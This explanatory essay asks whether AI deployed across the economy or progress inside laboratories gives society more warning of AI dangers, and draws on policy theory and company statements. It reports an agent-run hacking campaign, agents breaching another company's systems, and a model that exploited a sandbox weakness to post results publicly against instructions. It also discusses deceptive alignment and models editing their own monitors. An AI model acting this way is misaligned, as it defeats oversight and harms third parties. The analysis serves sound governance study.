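# Warning shots and time to adapt: AI that spreads through the economy versus AI progress inside laboratories

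## What a warning shot is, and the two paths AI progress could take

In AI governance, a warning shot is an event that alerts people to a larger danger from AI before that danger arrives. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, observes with some dismay that many people take for granted that governments will do little about the gravest risks until such an event happens. Whether a useful warning comes, and who can notice it, may depend on where advanced AI does most of its work.

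Suppose an AI system becomes able to break into almost any computer network. If hospitals, banks and offices are already using the system, a hospital might lose its records, and a bank might trace a theft to an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). Insurers might then raise their prices, and a regulator might start to ask questions. Alternatively, the company that built the system might keep it in-house for eight months, using it to write code and run experiments for the next model. In that case, people outside the company might not learn of the ability until the next model is finished.

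Some people expect deployment to teach society about AI's dangers in time for institutions to adapt. Others fear that progress inside laboratories will deprive society of those lessons. A third, gloomier view is that governments mostly ignore warnings, so it makes little difference how a warning reaches them.

### Diffusion-led and lab-internal progress

Progress is diffusion-led when AI changes society mainly through its use by many firms, agencies and people across the economy. Each adopter has to fit the technology to its own work and, in doing so, finds out where it fails. Some of those failures become public through complaints, lawsuits and audits. Change can go no faster than adoption, which is often slow.

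Progress is lab-internal when AI changes the world mainly by automating AI research inside the companies that build it. The pace then depends on research, and customers hardly affect it except as a source of money. Internal deployment, in which a company uses its own AI system before, or instead of, releasing it to customers, makes this path possible.

These two paths are the ends of a range, and a single company can be at several points on it at once. It may sell one model to the public and use the revenue to fund research, while its staff work with a stronger model. A good measure of where AI progress falls on this range is how long the best model on sale lags behind the best model in internal use. If the lag is a few weeks, outsiders can study nearly the same system that insiders have. If it is a year, and internal models improve quickly in that time, outsiders are studying an obsolete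 system. The other measure is how much of the improvement comes from research that the AI systems do themselves.

The far end of the range is the software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. A company starts with a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do its researchers' work. It runs many copies of the system, which find better training methods, so that the same chips can support more copies or more capable ones. These then find further improvements. The loop speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if it yields less than a doubling. Which happens depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Experiments also take up chips, which could slow the loop. This matters for warnings because the loop would need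 no new customers or data centres, which are what outsiders can most easily see.

### Competing definitions of a warning shot

The phrase "warning shot" comes from the military and the police. Steven Kelly, who co-wrote a report on loss of control over AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that a literal warning shot is often a last effort to prevent the worst before a confrontation escalates. A literal warning shot hurts nobody, and some participants in online debates about AI insist on that meaning, under which a shot that hits someone is not a warning shot. Most writers on AI use the phrase more loosely and disagree about what it means.

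*What is a "warning shot"?* notes that the loosest usage of the term covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. A self-driving car crash would qualify if enough people worried about it.

*Warning shot*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is near the other extreme. It reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later catastrophes and so indirectly lowers existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. It uses "warning sign" for the wider class of alarming events, which includes an exceptionally persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that creates common knowledge of an existential risk, meaning that everybody sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. The entry acknowledges that people use all three terms interchangeably. *Warning shots for AI existential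 risk*, a 2026 analysis, sets a lower bar for harm, describing warning shots as events that often do less-than-existential damage.

Under another approach, a demonstration counts as a warning shot whether or not it causes harm. A laboratory test in which a model deceives its evaluators or copies itself to another machine injures no one, but it may still show what later models could do. Kelly and colleagues at IST go further and replace the single event with a scale of five severity levels for signs that humans are losing control of an AI system. They consider the step from level three to level four the most important. At level three, people can still intervene and correct course, but at level four that ability may start to break down, perhaps because the system conceals what it does or works against its safeguards.

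Other definitions depend only on how the audience reacts. One forum definition calls a warning shot convincing when more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. A related proposal required an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who currently doubt the risk. A critic replied that this standard was very high, and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics. The proposer agreed that smaller events, which might persuade a tenth of the doubters, also deserved attention, and that a series of them could have the same effect as one big shock. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids part of this difficulty by distinguishing warning shots from successful warning shots, which lead to effective action and must meet eight criteria.

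Even when the facts are agreed, whether an event counts as a warning shot depends on the definition. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, partly disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent, running on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, did most of the work autonomously. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes the company's conclusion that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks had dropped substantially and would keep dropping. On the loosest definition, this was clearly a warning shot. It was also a strong demonstration, since the agent was working against real targets. By the EA Forum's standard it was at most a warning sign, because a hacking campaign is far less severe than a global catastrophe. It also fails the majority test, because most policymakers did not conclude that AI development should stop.

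Several of these definitions settle the argument about the two paths in advance. If any alarming event counts as a warning shot, there are plenty of them, and the fear that progress inside laboratories would remove them looks groundless. If only a catastrophe counts, no discovery inside a laboratory can be a warning shot. And if an event must persuade most policymakers to count, it makes no sense to ask whether policymakers ignore warning shots.

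A more useful definition of a warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger from AI credible to decision-makers while there is still time to act, whether or not it causes harm itself or leads them to act. By this definition, the 2025 operation was a warning shot to the extent that it led officials to take a larger danger seriously. This is hard to measure, since beliefs are harder to observe than deaths or votes, but the definition distinguishes between what happened, how people in power interpreted it, and what they then did.

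### Evidence, practice and political will

A warning can supply evidence of what an AI system can do, or what it tends to do when nobody is watching. It can give institutions practice, so that a regulator learns which records to demand and a hospital learns how to switch off a faulty system without losing its patients' data. It can also create political will, meaning a readiness to spend money and offend powerful interests. There is little reason to expect one event to do all three, though people often speak as if it would.

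A warning shot can provide evidence of danger without creating the will to act on it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* considers a language model that tries to deceive people and fails to do any real damage. Such an attempt will look incompetent, even endearing, like a threat from a small child. Two observers can have the same facts about a near miss and draw different conclusions, one that it was close and someone should act, the other that nothing bad happened.

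Governments can also gain the political will to act on AI without the evidence to guide them. *Warning shots* suggests that job losses could create the will to stop AI without an accident. That is plausible, but a government that acts because of unemployment won't have learned whether an AI system would resist being shut down, and it may well pass a law about jobs that doesn't address the other risks. The essay also argues more broadly that politicians don't need a disaster to make them act, because a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Its best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have understood before anyone had detonated one. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, though the same reader thought a vivid fictional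 scenario might be enough.

Practice mostly comes from repetition. A long run of small failures trains courts, insurers and inspectors, but it also gets everyone used to failure, a process that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls "frog boiling". One sudden disaster can create the will to act within a week, but institutions may have had no practice in responding. Diffusion-led progress should give institutions plenty of practice. Lab-internal progress might produce excellent evidence, since a company can watch its own systems closely, but only a few employees would have that evidence at first, and no outside institution would get any practice from it.

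### How events become policy

For decades, political scientists have studied how events lead to laws, and much of their vocabulary comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States to explain why some issues suddenly get attention while others wait for years. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

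Kingdon described three streams that run independently, side by side. The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to see as problems, because an indicator such as the unemployment rate has moved or because something dramatic has happened. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often long before anybody asks for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government. Occasionally the streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that law can change. Someone still has to use the window, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. Their skill is attaching a proposal they already have to a problem that has just attracted attention.

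Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to another problem before there is time to work out solutions from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Solutions may therefore have to exist before the attention comes. A proposal that reaches the agenda must still beat its competitors and win formal adoption. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) bases its advice on the distinction between reaching the agenda and being adopted. An alarming AI event directly affects only the problem stream. People still have to write a bill, and the event changes the balance of interests only if they use it to do so.

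Kingdon used "focusing event" broadly for the push that a problem sometimes needs, which could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, who did much to make the idea testable, limits the term to disasters and crises. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) restates his definition of a potential focusing event as a rare, harmful event that affects a specific community and that elites and the mass public learn of simultaneously. *During Disaster* (2021) adds that the event is sudden. Such events are called "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its effects appear. Birkland looked for those effects in the two years after an event.

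Birkland's evidence comes from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster*, he compared the size of each event, in deaths or property damage, and the number of people it might reasonably affect with what happened to the political agenda afterwards. Birkland (1998), *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often fight afterwards to widen the issue or contain it. By 2019 he thought his earlier theory was too mechanical, and argued that a focusing event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but doesn't guarantee any change. Advocates of a new policy try to act quickly while people are still alarmed, and their opponents try to delay until the costs of acting become clear. People can also draw different lessons from the same event, as countries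 did about nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

Focusing events and warning shots overlap but are not the same. A laboratory test that harms no one can be a warning shot but not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and a deadly failure of an AI system can be a focusing event without pointing to a larger danger. The condition that elites and the public learn of the event together is the hard one for lab-internal progress to meet. If a model does something alarming inside a company, the staff know first, then the management, and then perhaps a government. If the company then invites a minister to watch the model break into a test network, the demonstration is a focusing event for Kingdon, who counts personal experience, but not for Birkland. It may persuade the minister, but it puts no public pressure on the minister's colleagues.

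### The feedback channels

A feedback channel is a route by which people outside a laboratory learn what AI systems can do or what harm they have done. The main ones are these:

- Harm to users. A patient or customer suffers, then complains, sues or talks to a journalist. Someone has to connect the injury with the AI system, and people often dismiss strange behaviour in products as "glitches", as Mariami Tkeshelashvili of IST points out.
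- Harm to third parties, who never chose to use the system. Attackers with AI coding agents breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and the speed at which they produced code gave the agents away, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*.
- Economic disruption. Lost jobs and falling wages show up in statistics, usually late and mixed with other causes.
- Independent study of released products, by researchers and auditors who test whatever they can buy or download.
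- Company disclosure, such as Anthropic's account of the hacking operation of 2025. A company may also prefer to conceal misuse, or may not have kept the records that would reveal it.
- Leaks, from employees or from anyone else with access to a company's internal documents.
- The visible footprint of data centres: construction sites, power connections and purchases of chips. These indicate how much computing a company has, and very little about what it does with it.

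An AI system can disrupt the economy, harm its users or be studied as a released product only if people outside the company use it. Harm to third parties usually requires outside use too, but a model without any customers can still do damage outside a laboratory. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. If almost all progress happened inside laboratories, outsiders would have to learn about it from such accidents, from the footprint of the data centres, and from what people inside the companies decided to tell them.

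## The case that deployment across the economy gives society lessons and time

Most feedback channels work only when people outside a company use its AI systems. People who are hopeful about warnings expect AI to change lives mainly through ordinary use, which they expect to spread slowly. Customers, courts and regulators would then encounter AI's failures while those failures are still small enough to survive and correct.

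Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that ordinary institutions could not control.

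### The argument, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four processes. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often through changes to organisations, habits and laws. Each process has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in how people live.

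Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Owners gained from it only once they had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Nobody could work out these changes in advance, so firms had to experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and each one has to find out for itself where the technology fits. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most of them may ignore it or use it for trivial things.

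The next premise is that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when researchers develop it. A model that can diagnose disease neither helps nor harms a patient until a clinic uses it. Many decisions come between the capability and its effect, and someone can intervene at each one. For example, the clinic can refuse to buy the system, or a regulator can attach conditions to its use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of research matters less than people think. They say this holds even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, because many of the limits on a system's power are outside it.

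The argument about warnings depends heavily on this premise, because slow diffusion gives no protection against serious harm that a system can do before anyone has sold or bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics, so their argument doesn't cover one of the areas where mistakes could do the most harm.

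Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that AI spreads slowest where errors are most dangerous. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting, and to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices. The list is good evidence about predictions of individual behaviour, but weaker evidence about AI agents that write software or operate computer systems, which face no comparable regulator in most countries.

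If all this is right, people should discover an AI system's errors while little depends on it. Organisations don't normally hand important decisions to a system that has failed at unimportant ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with a larger job. Real failures have sometimes followed this pattern. Bing's early chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected people to have. The failure was public and embarrassing but did little damage.

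This step works only if a system's behaviour at low stakes is a good guide to its behaviour at high stakes. A deceptively aligned system appears to do what people want during testing and early use, then acts differently once it has enough power. Such a system would pass each trial and give no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can detect deceit by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems, and can add security measures outside the model. This answer will not satisfy people who fear that a very capable system could defeat all these checks, and no amount of experience with less capable systems can fully settle the matter.

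### Sepsis, self-driving cars and the Flash Crash

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The inputs on which Epic had trained the model included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. The model therefore looked good on past records, where the prescription was already on file, but did badly with patients whom no doctor had yet diagnosed.

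In this case, use exposed an error that testing had missed. Hospitals had already installed the tool by then, which shows that patients can be harmed before such an error is found. The error was detectable because sepsis soon becomes apparent, so a hospital can compare the model's alerts with the patients who turned out to be ill and count the cases it missed.

Self-driving cars are a better example of slow diffusion. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, learned to beat every human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology again. Unlike a lost game, a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually.

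Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety contributed to commercial success among self-driving car companies. Waymo, which they describe as conservative and relatively open, came to lead the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Regulators at several levels of government gathered evidence and set standards, and they could revoke licences. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is plausible for Cruise, since a company without a licence cannot carry passengers. But four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and they say that the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive, with consequences for the company that are still unclear.

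Their example of rules following a new danger is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Many people think automated high-frequency trading contributed. Afterwards the authorities introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. This is about as well as society can learn from an accident, but it does not show errors surfacing before a technology has spread, because automated trading was already common enough to help move the whole market.

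In all three cases, people noticed the harm quickly and could trace it to a product or practice. Each industry also had established regulators with the authority to demand changes. A new use of AI may have neither advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society "can and must" regulate new dangerous uses as they arise, but this recommendation leaves open whether governments will.

### "Diffuse and salient"

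Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reached the same hopeful conclusion through a different argument, about jobs. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they predicted that AI's rise will be "diffuse and salient". They mean that automation will transform a large share of the economy, not just research, and that most people will see its effects and find them disruptive, for instance because it displaces workers on a large scale.

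The heads of the leading AI companies often speak as if AI's main contribution will be to science. Erdil and Barnett reply that research is a smaller part of the economy than this suggests. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. A company with an AI system that can do human work will therefore earn most by selling it for ordinary jobs.

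Erdil and Barnett also expect ordinary jobs to be easier to automate fully than research. An official occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of these require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The other eight require laboratory work, coordinating with other people or managing long projects. The pair argue that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

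If waves of automation come before explosive economic growth or rapid scientific progress, voters will already have lived through several disruptions that could serve as warnings. Erdil and Barnett conclude that it is a mistake to assume public opinion about AI will stay roughly as it is until the most dramatic changes arrive. Politicians who seem unwilling to change their positions today may face voters with very different views on AI.

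The prediction is weakest for AI research, the field that matters most for progress inside laboratories. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, whereas medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples. An AI company could therefore automate much of its own research without first automating biology, real estate or retail. It might do so even if ordinary jobs offered more revenue, because it would expect the research to give it a better model than its rivals have. Erdil and Barnett address AI research separately and argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop a software intelligence explosion early, but they admit that the evidence on this is poor. Without that argument, research's small share of the economy is weak evidence about what happens inside an AI company.

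Erdil and Barnett's optimism about warnings also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's, and the two are partly in tension. Narayanan and Kapoor think that rapid and widespread job losses are unlikely and that society has decades to adapt, but on their view it may never get a shock large enough to hold its attention. Erdil and Barnett expect several large shocks, and think economic growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. Society would then be alarmed but might have much less time to adapt. The alarm would be mostly about jobs and would provide little evidence about AI's other dangers.

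### Iterative deployment, and what became of it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made learning from deployment a company strategy. Under this strategy, called iterative deployment, it releases increasingly capable systems, studies how people use each one and improves its safeguards as it goes. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, explains why the company preferred this to a single leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and pass regulation while the stakes are relatively low. The company also distrusted planning without experience, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. By deploying weaker versions first, it hoped to reduce the number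 of situations in which people would have only one chance to get things right.

Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI tied the strategy to a forecast of how AI would progress. The company had once expected AGI to arrive at a single, discontinuous moment. On that view, the only way to practise for the moment was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which the company said was why it had at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now saw AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems, so it believed the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

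Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of that post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since given a slightly different account in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to discover iterative deployment. On this account, caution and gradual release developed together, and a company need not choose between them.

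Iterative deployment is meant to teach both the company and society, but a case from 2026 shows that a company can learn without society doing so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and was available only to a limited number of the company's staff. They saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's messaging system. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work. It then restored limited access.

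OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment. It was an engineering success, because use revealed what testing had missed. But the users were OpenAI's employees, so no hospital learned how to switch off such a model and no regulator learned which records to ask for. Outsiders learned most of what they know from the company's own account. Deployment inside a laboratory can improve the company's safeguards while giving society very little practice.

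OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly alter its plans. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that if AI is a normal technology, society will have a chance to adapt and conventional policy should work. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, it argued, typical regulation may not achieve much, and governments will have to coordinate more closely. In April 2026 Altman broadened iterative deployment into a principle of resilience, under which society contends with each new level of capability in turn. He also said there might be periods when OpenAI would have to give users less freedom in exchange for more safety.

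Such restrictions arrived later in 2026. In September OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to release Astra but keep its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before it could be released to customers. It was also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of that month, according to The Free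 Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company proposed that developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI has not abandoned iterative deployment, but it has come to want more evidence of safety before release. In 2023 it expected release to supply much of that evidence, and by late 2026 it wanted stronger evidence beforehand. This seems right for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but it weakens the case that deployment gives society lessons and time. The longer a company holds back its best models, the more of what the public learns comes from models that are already out of date.

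Deployment gives society lessons, but it also pays for the research that shortens the time for acting on them. The newsletter edition of OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, from August 2026, describes a "flywheel" in which broad access brings in customers, their revenue pays for computing power, and that computing power produces more capable models. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk in 2023, when it listed the acceleration of an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment.

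### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Slow diffusion restrains people who need a budget, a manager's approval and a licence, but not criminals, who can act without them. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but thought they were far too relaxed about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a 2026 reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan granted his central point, that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

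Slow diffusion may even make matters worse. A hospital might take two years to buy and approve an AI tool that finds security holes in its network, while a gang can attack the hospital with a similar tool the week it becomes available. The delays that protect patients from a faulty sepsis model would then leave them exposed to AI-assisted attacks.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that their view of misuse rests on resilience and the balance between attack and defence, and never depended on slow diffusion. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt, and the balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. When computer worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to computers, and software companies paid people to report flaws, got better at patching them, and made browsers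 and operating systems harder to attack. Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although they were free for anyone to use, they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan would apply the same approach to biology. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment, and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

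Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting AI models because they think restriction buys little time. AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around as the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. That interval is an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. If it lasts only a few months, they say, the urgent task is to prepare for its end. They still think that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time.

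The reply is strong on what societies should do, but its historical comparison is weaker. A fuzzer finds possible flaws and a person decides what to do with them, whereas a model at OpenAI's Critical level can exploit the flaws by itself. Defenders may still gain the advantage, but the record of fuzzers can't show that they will. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time, since many of them have poor defences.

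Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of local bodies to improve their defences, and that the US government is not known for being good at any of this. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, which makes restriction tempting even where resilience would work better. Kapoor and Narayanan call the federal response on resilience so far underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

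The objection therefore changes the hopeful case a good deal. Institutions can respond to accidents in ordinary use after seeing what goes wrong, but they have to build defences against misuse before the harm occurs, when their only warning may be a test result.

### Harms that are hard to see and tools that are hard to give up

Society may learn very little from some harms of deployment, even when they reach many people. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in their feeds, may have made many teenagers a little more anxious, but there is no identifiable moment of injury. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms have done, and regulators have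 been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the risks that matter most are ones like rising inequality, the erosion of trust and the decline of a free press. No one can trace these harms to a single product on a single day. This is awkward for the paper's argument that society can learn from deployment, because the feedback that works well for a crash or a missed diagnosis is weakest for the risks the paper ranks highest.

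People also look for harm in the wrong places. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They sensibly conclude that institutions should prepare to respond to surprises and rely less on forecasts. That requires someone to collect evidence of harm, which deployment does not do by itself. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, draws on news reports, so it records what journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend requiring reports of harmful events, protecting whistleblowers and doing more research on how people actually use AI, all of which would help.

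People's everyday uses of AI also limit what they can learn about it. OpenAI wrote in late 2025 that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how people commonly used AI and what it could do was immense. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes learns something about its mistakes with recipes, but may learn nothing about AI's ability to hack, even after months of access to a system that can run a hacking campaign.

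Even a lesson that everyone understands can come too late to be easy to act on. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built systems around it, including seatbelts. The comparison is fair but not wholly reassuring, because whole cities depended on cars by the time the rules were strict. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the first decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility, and that transport standards have had more than a century to develop.

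In what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what needs changing. By the time its harms are plain, it is hard to change because people have built their work around it. Electrification, an example used in the argument for slow diffusion, also illustrates this dilemma. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric power, which gave everyone time to adjust, but once they had done so they could hardly go back to steam.

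AI could create another kind of dependence, because many products may rely on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a weakness in a shared model would expose every application built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. They use this to argue against policies that concentrate AI in a few companies, and they favour competition and open models instead. But concentration can also arise without such policies, if most firms buy the best model available. A regulator who found a dangerous flaw in that model would then have to choose between leaving it in service and interrupting thousands of businesses at once. A hospital that has let its typists go, for example, can't switch off its AI dictation system overnight, even if its doctors have clearly seen it fail.

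## The case that automated research inside laboratories removes the feedback

The public can learn from deployment, even belatedly, only if someone outside the company uses the AI system. People who fear lab-internal progress expect the most important systems to have no outside users when outsiders most need to learn about them. Meanwhile, the company would occasionally release a product to the public, but its own staff would already have moved on from it.

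Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) discuss this fear most fully in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They predict that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them.

### Why a company might keep its best system to itself

AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A system that could do their jobs might give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions, and Stix and colleagues suggest that the income from selling access to it could seem small compared with the gains from using it. If the first company to build AGI can take most of the market, it also has little reason to sell its rivals a tool that would help them catch up. In 2025 companies were racing to release models, but Stix and colleagues thought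 this could quickly reverse, with each company hiding its best work.

They had only limited evidence that the change had begun. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a tool for synthetic speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a superintelligence, which suggests that it will keep every earlier system to itself.

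These cases show that companies sometimes delay releasing models, but not that they do so in order to automate research. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine, and safety was also a reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. But the motive makes little difference to how much warning the public gets, because people learn no more from a model withheld out of caution than from one withheld to get ahead.

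A company that releases a model usually tests it first, often with outside help, and publishes some account of the model's abilities. It adds safeguards, because a scandal would drive customers away. It may also release the model in stages and learn from early users. The company doesn't have to do any of this for a model it uses only internally. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they may discover a dangerous ability only by accident. An internal system may also be able to change the code that trains its successors, or even the code that monitors it, and no outsider checks whether it should have that access.

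Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculative, because companies had published little about their internal practice. Some of it is also out of date, since OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a new model. But the review is internal, so it doesn't inform anyone outside the company.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public has a stake in internal deployment even if the products it can buy are safe, because internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment. How a company uses its best system today determines which products will exist next year, and how soon.

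### Tests before release come too late

Most safety testing of AI takes place shortly before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, argues against relying on this. It compares the practice with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing just before sale makes sense for those products because the main danger is to the customer.

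An AI system can endanger the public before it has any customers. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power could use to run the model. An employee can misuse it. The system itself, working as an agent, may pursue a goal that nobody intended, even during training, and might sabotage research or copy its weights to another computer. If a company uses a model internally for eight months and tests it only in the ninth, the test comes too late to prevent any of this in those eight months.

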